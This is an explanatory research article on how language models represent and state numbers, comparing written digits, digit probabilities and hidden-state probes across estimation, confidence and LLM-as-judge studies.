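# Measuring Numerical Judgements in Language Models from Stated Numbers and Hidden States

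## How a language model holds a quantity and how it writes a number

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every fragment of text that might come next, adds one fragment, and repeats until the answer is complete. It writes numbers the same way, so an estimate, a rating or a confidence level comes out as a few digits. Before the first digit appears, the model has already turned the question into long lists of internal values, called activations. Researchers can fit simple statistical models to these activations to estimate the same quantity directly. This estimate often differs from the number the model writes, and in many published comparisons it is the more accurate of the two.

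Many studies and applications use only the number a model writes. Evaluators use a model's written confidence to decide when it should decline to answer, when it should try to correct itself and how far a user should trust it. Dai and Wang (2026) trace these uses through earlier research in *Beyond 0–100*. Forecasters give a model a series of past values and take the next number it writes as a prediction. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) aim to obtain such predictions with less computation. Users of model judges, which are language models that grade other systems' output, collect scores for translations or program code. Researchers also have models report their own confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes a prompt that requires "an integer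 between 0 and 100" and no other output.

### From the question to the hidden state

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025), a Bank of England project, compared the written answers of open models with estimates from their activations. One of its questions was "What was the unemployment rate in Orange County, California in 2019?"

The model first cuts the text into tokens, fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and models differ in how they split numbers. Qwen models and early Llama versions give each digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 100 takes one token in Llama 3, three in Qwen and Gemma, and four in Mistral and Phi, which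 use an extra token for the space in front. The evidence for closed models is indirect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts on two Claude models and found a rise at every third digit, which fits a tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left, cutting 2019 into 201 and 9.

Next the model swaps each token for a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, the main model in the Bank of England work, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. Each layer makes two additions to the list: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms what has accumulated at a single position. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), lightly simplified, the update at layer ℓ is

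h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The hidden state is the list h(ℓ) at one layer and one token position, so a short question has hundreds of hidden states. Those at the last token are the most useful for an estimate. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so only the last position can combine the county, the statistic and the year. Buckmann and colleagues mostly used the 25th layer at that position.

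Quantities can be read approximately from a model's hidden states. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave addition problems to Llama 2 and Mistral models and found that a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state closely tracks the logarithm of each number in the problem. However, at every layer, fewer than half of the numbers estimated this way fell within 1% of the true value.

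Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied quantities that the prompt does not contain, such as birth years and populations, and tested whether the model's internal value affects its answer. Llama 2 13B correctly gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. When the researchers added a "birth year" direction to the hidden state in small, increasing amounts, the written year jumped to 1929, then 1932, then 1941. The same treatment took the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion.

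Researchers disagree about how the internal values are spaced. Different groups have reported logarithmic spacing, linear spacing and separate codes for each digit, and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also reviews evidence for wave-like codes. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, attributes much of the disagreement to method. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, distances between hidden states followed the ratios between numbers, so 10 and 20 were roughly as far apart as 100 and 200. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, which would explain why linear tools also succeed. Digit structure was present but weaker. The count of digits accounted for 8–15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm of the number.

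### From the hidden state to the digits

To write something, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and computes from it a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over all tokens j

Suppose the token 3 has a probability of 0.40, the token 4 has a probability of 0.35, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.25. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is 3. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would produce a 4 in about 35% of runs. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to produce the next token, perhaps a decimal point, and then again for the digit after that.

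A number's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable number. Suppose the first digit is 3 with probability 0.40 or 4 with probability 0.35, and a decimal point always follows. Greedy decoding picks 3. After "3." the model spreads its probability over the ten possible digits, none above 0.15, so no number starting with 3 has a probability above 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06. After "4." it gives 0 a probability of 0.50, so 4.0 has a probability of 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175.

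A number's size also becomes clear only in later tokens, since a first digit of 3 may begin 3.1, 31 or 3,100. Yet the hidden state before the first digit already contains much of the information about the number. Piskorz and colleagues trained a small network on Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the end of a number series, and it predicted the next number's order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. On series scaled between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was 0.006 for the average of the model's sampled answers and 0.015 for the greedy answer. They suspect that the greedy answer is harder to recover because it is a by-product of choosing token by token.

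Su and Lease (2026) point out in *RELISH* that the standard training objective for language models penalises a wrong token without regard to numerical distance. If the right answer is 1.0, the objective does not favour 0.9 over 0.1. A model can still learn which numbers are close, but it has to learn this from its training text.

### Three places to read the number

The walk through the model passes three points at which an outsider can take a reading.

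| Where | What it yields for Orange County | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Written digits | The stated number, such as 3.1 | Ordinary use of the model |
| Digit probabilities | How likely 3, 4 and the other candidates were | Access to token probabilities |
| Hidden state | An estimate computed from the 4,096 numbers | Access to activations, plus labelled examples |

The probabilities a model gives to each rating can distinguish essays that receive the same written rating. Suppose a model judge grades an essay from 1 to 5 and gives probability 0.05 to a 3, 0.55 to a 4 and 0.40 to a 5. With greedy decoding, the model writes 4. The digit-probability score, which averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, is 0.15 + 2.20 + 2.00 = 4.35. If 4 were also the most likely rating for a second essay, but most of the remaining probability were on 3, the model would again write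 4 but the score would be lower.

Researchers read a quantity from a language model's hidden states with a probe, a small, usually linear model that they train to predict the quantity while the language model stays fixed. This requires access to the model's activations, and Buckmann and colleagues knew of no leading proprietary provider that offers it. They studied models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), while Su and Lease studied models with 8 to 32 billion and Cacioli studied models with 7 to 9 billion. It is largely unknown whether the largest commercial systems hold quantities in the same way.

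### The verbalisation gap

The verbalisation gap is how much less accurate or informative a model's stated number is than a readout of the same quantity from its hidden state. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a large gap on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 50–70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the same models' hidden states picked the larger number 93.5–98.9% of the time.

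A probe needs labelled examples because nothing in a list of 4,096 numbers shows which combination of them represents an unemployment rate, or in what units. The written answer is already a number and gets no such training, so the usual comparison is between a readout trained on the task and an untrained one.

In practice, whether a probe predicts better than the model's stated number depends on how it reads the hidden states, and a badly chosen probe can do no better or even worse. Su and Lease averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a text and fitted a linear model to the result. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the true scores, compared with 0.61 for asking the language model.

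Saying that a model's digits understate what its hidden state holds means that the digits convey less information, not that the number is smaller. Stated confidence, the probability a model gives when asked how likely it is to be right, is usually too high. In tests by Dai and Wang, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 out of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

### Two measures: Spearman correlation and AUROC

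The size of a gap depends on the measure. For estimates such as unemployment rates, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same cases. It is 1 when the orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, the formula for n cases is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks. Imagine four counties with true unemployment rates of 2, 4, 6 and 9%, for which a model writes 3, 5, 4 and 10. The true ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the written ones 1, 3, 2, 4. Two counties are each out by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. All four written rates are wrong, and the correlation is still high, because only the order counts.

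On this measure, Buckmann and colleagues found almost no gap between Llama 3 8B's written answers and the probe for unemployment, the statistic in the Orange County question. Across US counties, the correlation was 0.65 for the written answers and 0.63 for the probe. For the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, a much less quoted statistic, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.71.

Confidence needs a different measure because each answer is either right or wrong. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Here the positive cases are right answers. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 95 and 80, and two wrong ones with confidence 90 and 60. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 80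 against 90, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half, so a model that wrote 95 every time would get 0.5, the same as guessing. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it measures discrimination (how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones) and not calibration (whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time).

### How the digits fall short

A stated number can lose information in four ways, which need different remedies. The invented counties, whose true rates are 2, 4, 6 and 9%, illustrate all four.

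| Failing | Written rates | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to favourite values | 4, 4, 4, 8 | 0.77 |
| Shifted scale | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 1 |
| Loss of order | 6, 2, 9, 4 | 0 |
| No answer | 2, none, 6, none | 1, over the two answered |

Rounding is easy to see in stated confidence. Across the six main models that Dai and Wang tested on a 0–100 scale, the three most frequent values made up 78–92% of answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available integers. The models' answers carried between 0.95 and 1.88 bits of information each, compared with 6.66 bits if answers were spread evenly over the scale. A shorter scale does not necessarily fix this. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Qwen3-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 9 but used only seven distinct values, and most of its ratings were 8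 or 9. One plausible cause is that some numbers appear far more often than others in training text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) starts from the observation that leading digits in real data tend to be small.

When a model's scale is shifted, its numbers can be in the right order but at the wrong level. GPT-5.2 most often stated a confidence of 95, and it was right on 85% of those questions. The scale can also shift when the question changes. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the range from 0 to 60, the answers should have spread out over the new range, but they stayed bunched near the top. Recalibration can correct a consistent shift by using labelled examples to map scores onto a better scale without reversing their order.

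It cannot restore the order of quantities when the written answers have lost it. In the comparisons that Yuchi and colleagues ran, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever the two numbers were. Cacioli found that two models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their hidden states arranged both in order of size. Among the economic statistics, written answers for the number of businesses per 100,000 people had a correlation of 0.03 with the true values across US counties, against 0.68 for the probe. For burglary rates across EU regions, the correlation was −0.43 for written answers, so regions with higher rates tended to get lower numbers, and 0.62 for the probe.

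Models sometimes reply without a number, and how often they do depends a lot on the prompt's wording. Buckmann and colleagues got an overdue-mortgage figure for every county when they asked the model to complete a sentence, but for only 20% of counties when they put five worked examples before the question. A probe can give an estimate whether or not the model writes a number, because the hidden state exists before the first token of the reply. Their comparison scores the written answers and the probe on the same cases and drops implausible written values, such as unemployment above 50%. Missing and implausible answers therefore do not count against the written numbers in the correlations above.

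## Taking a number from the output: written digits, repeated samples and digit probabilities

When researchers compare a model's stated number with its hidden state, the stated number depends on the prompt, how the model picks its tokens and which digits in the reply they count as the answer. Poor choices can make the stated number look worse than necessary and so exaggerate the gap between it and the hidden state. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from language models used as judges, because a judge can rate thousands of texts on one short scale and researchers can compare its ratings with human preferences.

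### Wording and scale

A rating prompt usually gives the text, a criterion and a range, and asks only for a score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tried three wordings of such a prompt with two small judges on three datasets. The average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.32 for their default wording, 0.30 for a variant they call critical and 0.23 for one based on a rubric. The critical variant still had the highest correlation in 4 of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and scale. For a Qwen judge rating translations from 1 to 10, it raised the correlation by 0.30.

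The best range also varies. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with human raters on a 0–5 scale. Liu and colleagues compared five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, in 30 combinations of dataset and model, and each range was best at least once. When they chose the scoring method for each combination on one set of labelled examples and tested it on another, the average correlation was 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5. Picking the best method with hindsight would have given 0.257, so the labelled examples helped only a little. Liu and colleagues therefore want published results to state the range and how the score was extracted.

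A longer scale does not always produce finer ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had model judges rate two responses separately and measured how often the ratings tied under greedy decoding. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs tied on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%. Models keep giving the same few values on long scales, as they do when they state confidence or economic figures.

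### The digit-probability score

Ties often hide a difference that the token probabilities still show. Suppose a judge rates two texts from 0 to 9 and gives the ratings these probabilities:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Stated rating | Digit-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.35 |
| Text B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7 | 6.65 |

With greedy decoding the judge writes 7 for both. As a formula, the digit-probability score is

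score = Σ r × P(r)

The probability-weighted average is 6 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.35 for text A and 6 × 0.40 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.05 = 6.65 for text B. The scores differ by 0.70 because the judge assigns more probability to 8 than to 6 for text A, and the reverse for text B.

Repeated sampling estimates the same score. If the judge samples one rating for each text from these probabilities, text A gets the higher rating 60% of the time, text B gets it 6% of the time, and the two tie 34% of the time. Averaging ten ratings per text almost always gives the right order, because the standard error of each average is about 0.18. Reading the probabilities gives the exact score from a single run.

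Sampling is still useful when the provider does not reveal token probabilities, or when the judge writes out its reasoning before the rating. In the second case, the probabilities at the rating depend on that particular reasoning. Another run might reason differently and produce a different rating, so only repeated runs show the full spread of ratings.

Sampled ratings also depend on the sampling temperature, which sharpens the token probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of a 7 for text A rises from 55% to 60%. The average rating barely changes here, but in general the average of samples matches the digit-probability score only at a temperature of 1.

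### Finding the number in the reply

A reply that contains reasoning may include several numbers, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts", before the rating. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, describes a parser that uses three rules to find the rating. It first looks for "Score:" and takes the next digit from 1 to 5. If that label is missing, it looks for the word "score" or "rating" followed closely by such a digit. If it finds neither, it takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the reply. A manual check of 300 replies found no errors. The last rule is the riskiest, since a reply that never gives a rating may still contain such a digit.

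Some replies contain no rating, and a digit-probability score needs a rule for them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, have judges score answers from 0 to 100, or write a refusal marker if the answer declined the request. They read the judge's probabilities for its first token and add up those of all valid scores. This sum is the numeric mass, m, and the score is

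score = Σ r × P(r) / m

Suppose the judge gives 70 a probability of 0.30, 90 a probability of 0.20 and the refusal marker a probability of 0.10, with the remaining 0.40 spread over ordinary words. The numeric mass is 0.50, and the score is (0.30 × 70 + 0.20 × 90) / 0.50 = 39 / 0.50 = 78. Without dividing by the numeric mass, the score would be 39, far below both 70 and 90. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the formula without the division, which is correct only if the probabilities of the numbers sum to 1.

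Domingues and colleagues treat the answer as a refusal when the marker is more probable than all the scores together. If the scores and the marker have a combined probability below 0.25, they leave the case out of the main analysis and report it separately. Excluding cases can make a judge look more accurate than it is, because the cases it cannot rate may also be the ones it would get wrong.

Providers may also return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returned the top 20, and gave any missing rating a probability of 0.00001. This substitution hardly affects the average on a five-point scale, but on a scale from 0 to 100, 20 tokens cannot cover all 101 ratings, and some of them may be ordinary words.

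Different tokens can also represent the same answer, for example with and without a leading space. For yes/no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". The result ranks answers much more finely than a sampled verdict, which can take only two values.

### Numbers longer than one token

The simple formula fails when a rating takes more than one token. In models that write each digit as a separate token, "10" begins with the token "1". A judge about to give a 10 on a 1–10 scale therefore puts a high probability on "1", which the formula counts as a rating of 1.

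This can reverse the order of two texts. Suppose that whenever the judge starts with "1", it goes on to write 10:

| | P("1") | P("8") | P("9") | Score counting "1" as 1 | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Text D | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 4.2 | 9.6 |

Text D is the better one, yet the faulty score puts it far behind. To correct the score, the researcher runs the model again with "1" already written and reads the probability of each continuation:

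P(10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1")

P(1) = P("1") × P(no further digit after "1")

A scale from 0 to 9 avoids the problem, as does the 1–9 scale that Wang and colleagues used for their main results. Another solution is to compute the probability of every complete rating, token by token, and divide each by the sum of them all. The right choice depends on the tokeniser. Llama-3.1-70B writes each number from 0 to 100 as a single token, so Domingues and colleagues can read a 0–100 scale from the first token of its output.

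Open-ended quantities, such as an unemployment rate, are harder because they have no short list of possible answers. The practical method is to sample many complete numbers and take their average, or their median if a few samples are far out of range.

### Ties and unstable ratings in twelve judges

The most detailed comparison of written ratings, digit probabilities and hidden states in judges is by Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They tested 12 open judges with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, three of them trained specifically as judges. The judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time, without a reference answer. Each prompt had a preferred and a rejected response, and each response received ten ratings, sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

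The same response often got different ratings. For the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, between 70% and 80% of ratings matched the response's most common rating. For Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B, between 40% and 50% did.

The ratings also bunched near the top. On the 1–10 scale, preferred responses often scored above 8, and some judges' ratings of rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8. To see how many ties this caused, the researchers compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement requires the preferred response to have the higher rating, while lenient agreement also accepts a tie, so the difference between the two is the share of ties.

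| Judge and scale | Strict agreement (%) | Lenient agreement (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 92.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 88.3 | 27.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 85.9 | 69.0 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 33.8 |

On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the wrong response higher in 7.4% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. The ten-point scale broke some of these ties, mostly correctly, raising right orderings by 11.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM2.5 20B, the extra distinctions were no better than chance, with right orderings rising by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8.

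### What digit probabilities and probes add

Girrbach and colleagues then compared three other ways to get a rating. The first was the digit-probability score on a scale from 0 to 10. The second was the probability of "yes" when the judge decides whether a response is good. The third was a probe trained on the hidden state at the position where the rating would begin, using examples of good and bad responses.

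In ten pairwise benchmarks, a method had to give the preferred response the higher score, and the researchers broke ties in the written ratings at random. In seven single-rating benchmarks, they measured the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and ratings by people or GPT-4. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so it depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The table gives averages. If a probe has two values, each comes from a different set of training examples.

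| Judge | Pairwise accuracy: written 1–10 | Digit probabilities | Probe | Single-rating correlation: written 1–10 | Digit probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.47, 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | not tested | 0.61 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | not tested | 0.63 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
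| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.36 | no result | 0.39, 0.40 |

For Phi-4, Llama and Selene, digit probabilities raised pairwise accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. On the single-rating tests, plain ten-point ratings did about as well as digit probabilities. A method loses half a point for each tie in a pairwise test, but giving a rating of 8 instead of 8.3 hardly changes a correlation. The reference ratings in the single-rating tests also come from five-point scales, which suits a method that gives whole numbers.

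The probes matched or beat written ratings on pairs but did worse on single ratings for Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good and bad labels pushes a probe's outputs towards the two extremes, which would lower a Pearson correlation even if the probe ranked the items correctly.

Prometheus failed with digit probabilities because its special training had fixed it to one output format, so it did not follow the prompt. All three Qwen judges did worse with digit probabilities than with written ratings, and for Qwen3 32B the single-rating correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.16. The researchers attributed Qwen's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but tokenisation is another plausible cause. Qwen writes 10 as two tokens, and their method reads only the next token on a scale that goes up to 10. Llama 3.3, which has a single token for 10, did not have this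 problem. Qwen3 14B's probabilities were also informative when the answer was "yes" or "no", with a pairwise accuracy of 0.78.

The benefit was larger when a judge had to rank many responses. The researchers collected responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each method's ranking with GPT-5-Mini's. For Llama 3.3 70B, the Spearman correlation was 0.30 for written ten-point ratings and 0.45 for digit probabilities. For Qwen3 14B, it was 0.40 for written ratings, −0.15 for digit probabilities, 0.46 for a probe trained on responses to prompts from the same collection as the test, and 0.37 for a second probe.

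These comparisons change the prompt as well as the way the rating is taken from the output. For written ratings, the judge is told to write detailed feedback first, while for digit probabilities it is told to give a single integer straight away. The ten-point prompt, as printed, also mistakenly specifies an integer between 1 and 5, although its rubric runs to 10. The judges must largely have followed the rubric, since many of their ratings were above 8.

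Wang and colleagues separated the two changes by taking both the greedy rating and the average from the same prompts. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated single responses without giving an explanation, its accuracy on the RewardBench preference benchmark was 84.0% with greedy ratings and 88.0% with averages. When its greedy ratings tied on the 9-point scale, the averages identified the better response 72% of the time. GPT-4o is a closed model, so the advantage extends beyond small open models.

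Writing an explanation first made the averages less useful. On the same benchmark, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. Wang and colleagues argue that the explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning and removes its initial uncertainty. Skipping the explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with averages, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with greedy ratings. Small judges still needed the explanation when choosing directly between two responses. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

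Liu and colleagues found that expected scores, their term for digit-probability scores, beat decoded ratings in most of their runs with individual judges. They left out of this count any run in which a judge gave every text the same rating, because rank correlation is undefined in that case. This probably favours decoded ratings, which are more likely than expected scores to be constant.

Their main system is a small network that learns from human scores how to combine six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They trained versions of it on different amounts of information from each judge and measured the correlation with human scores:

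| Information from each judge | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Decoded rating only | 0.263 |
| Expected score only | 0.310 |
| Decoded rating and expected score | 0.367 |
| Summaries of the rating probabilities | 0.378 |

The decoded rating and the expected score work better together than either does alone, probably because the difference between them shows whether the judge leaned higher or lower than the rating it gave. The expected score alone can hide a split between ratings. On a three-point scale, a judge that divides its probability equally between 1 and 3 has an expected score of 2, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 2. The last step in the table is small enough to be chance (p = 0.08), so for this system the decoded rating and expected score together gave most of the benefit.

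### Judging and formatting inside the model

Digit probabilities come from the same final step as the written digit, so any distortion just before that step affects both. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for such a distortion in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one example, two sentences both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

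The researchers propose that a model judges a text with one shared set of components, then uses separate branches to turn that judgement into a rating or a yes/no answer. They studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks: grammar, logical consistency, sentence similarity, the helpfulness of responses and the positivity of Yelp reviews. Each task had one version with ratings from 1 to 5 and another with labels such as "yes" and "no".

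Their method treats a model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward networks, joined by connections that carry one component's output to another. They made pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For each connection they estimated

importance ≈ (sender's output on prompt 1 − sender's output on prompt 2) · gradient at the receiver

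The gradient measures how much the digit-probability score would change if the receiver's input changed slightly. A connection is therefore important if it carries different information for the two texts and the rating is sensitive to that information.

The researchers traced the important connections for the rating and yes/no versions of a task. The connections common to both versions are the proposed shared evaluator, and the rest are the formatting branches. For Gemma-3-12B on grammar, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both versions, 9 only to the rating version and 5 only to the yes/no version. This overlap alone does not show what the components do, so the researchers also intervened in the models.

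Patching means running a model on one prompt of a pair while replacing the values of its most important connections with their values from the other prompt. If the score is 1.5 on the first prompt and 4.5 on the second, and patching raises the first to 4.2, it has recovered 2.7 of the 3.0-point difference, or 90%. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, patching at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference. Gemma-3-12B, for comparison, has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task. Patching randomly chosen connections recovered almost nothing. This shows that a small circuit carries the rating, but not that the circuit has two parts.

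The researchers tested whether the shared evaluator is specific to judging by setting the output of its components to zero and giving the models knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, but it fell to 20% when they removed an equal number of random components. In a second experiment, they disabled the evaluator's connections one after another, and ratings eventually collapsed on every task tested. This experiment replaced values with those from the opposite prompt instead of setting them to zero, so the two results are not directly comparable.

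**Transfer between formats.** The most direct test was to copy the shared evaluator's activations from a prompt with a top rating into a yes/no prompt that would otherwise get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to positive in at least 99% of pairs on four tasks and in 66% on Yelp reviews. In the other four models, it changed the answer in more than half of the pairs in only 2 of their 19 tests.

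Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the formatting branches, but they acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might also depend on the format. Steering with a direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating of logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94, which supports a shared signal. A direction taken from yes/no prompts did not raise ratings in the same way. This is consistent with separate formatting branches, but also with a judgement signal that is partly tied to the format. The evidence that judgement and formatting are cleanly separated is strong in Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker in other models.

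Gemma-3-12B is the clearest exception. Patching recovered almost none of the difference for helpfulness and Yelp reviews. Removing the evaluator reduced accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while removing random components reduced it to 56%. The components the model uses for judging seem to overlap with those it uses for factual knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching recovered at most about 40% of the difference on Yelp reviews.

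The researchers also copied activations in the other direction, from positive yes/no prompts into rating prompts. The digit-probability score rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 tests. But in all but two tests, the most probable rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs, so anyone who looked only at the written digit would have missed most of these changes.

Finally, they compared four readouts with human labels. The single-direction readout measures one direction in the output of one attention head. It is trained on the model's own ratings and no human labels, whereas the probe is trained on human labels. The table shows Spearman correlations averaged over the five models.

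| Readout | Sentence similarity | Yelp reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable digit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Digit probabilities | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Single direction | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

Digit probabilities did better than the most probable digit in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The probe was best on sentence similarity in four of the five models. On helpfulness, where the probe was trained on at most 200 labelled examples with thousands of activations as inputs, digit probabilities did better than the probe in four models.

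On Yelp reviews, digit probabilities were the best readout in all five models. Feldhus and colleagues point out that the 1–5 scale in the prompt matches the reviewers' star ratings, which leaves little for a hidden-state readout to add. Even the most probable digit beat the probe in every model, so the probe revealed no verbalisation gap on this task.

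## Fitting a probe that reads a number from the hidden state

To read an unemployment rate from a model's hidden states, a researcher must choose what the probe should predict, which token and layer to read, how to scale the target, how strongly to regularize the probe, and which cases to hold out for testing. Any of these choices can change the result. The choice of target matters most because it determines what an accurate probe shows.

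### What the probe learns to predict

Suppose a county's true unemployment rate is 4% and the model usually writes 5%. The researcher can label the county's hidden state with either number. The probe learns to predict whichever kind of number is used to label all the counties, so if the labels are the model's answers, it learns to predict the model's mistakes too. The hidden states and the fitting method are the same either way. For essays and other texts with no true value, the labels are often ratings by people.

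| Labels | What an accurate probe shows |
|---|---|
| True values | The truth can be estimated from the hidden state |
| The model's own outputs | The answer is predictable before the model writes it |
| Human ratings | The hidden state contains information that tracks people's judgements |

A probe trained on true values can succeed even if the model never computed the answer. Buckmann and colleagues also fitted probes to hidden states from prompts that named a region or a firm but no statistic. These probes did worse than full-prompt probes for regions, but equally well on most variables for US firms. Since the prompts had not asked for a firm's total assets, the probe must have estimated them from general information about the firm.

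A probe fitted to human ratings learns the raters' standards, which may differ from the model's. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) describes probes that predict human scores for essays from the hidden states of 25 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On the two longer of three writing tasks, the probes did better than chance could explain. Such a probe may agree with the raters more closely than the model's stated rating does, even if the model has stated its own judgement accurately. For example, if the raters reward long essays and the model does not, the probe will learn to reward length.

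The labels used for training can also differ from those used for testing. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small network on the true values of several statistics and the model's written answers for one more, then tested it on the true values of that last statistic. The network's estimates had a correlation with the true values that was on average 7.2 percentage points higher than that of the written answers, even though its training included no true values for that statistic. When they left the written answers out of training, the network usually did worse than the written answers themselves. Although individual written answers were poor labels, together they were good enough to indicate which statistic the network should estimate.

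The same choice arises with confidence, where a probe can learn either whether answers are right or what confidence the model will state.

### Which token and which layer

The last token of a number in the prompt is the natural place to read its value. Zhu and colleagues found that in models with one token per digit, the hidden state builds up the value as the digits arrive. At the "3" in 12345678, a probe can read 123, so a researcher who probes too early recovers only part of the number. A probe can still read the full value at later tokens, though less accurately at the very last one. For an estimate the model has not yet written, researchers usually probe the last token of the prompt.

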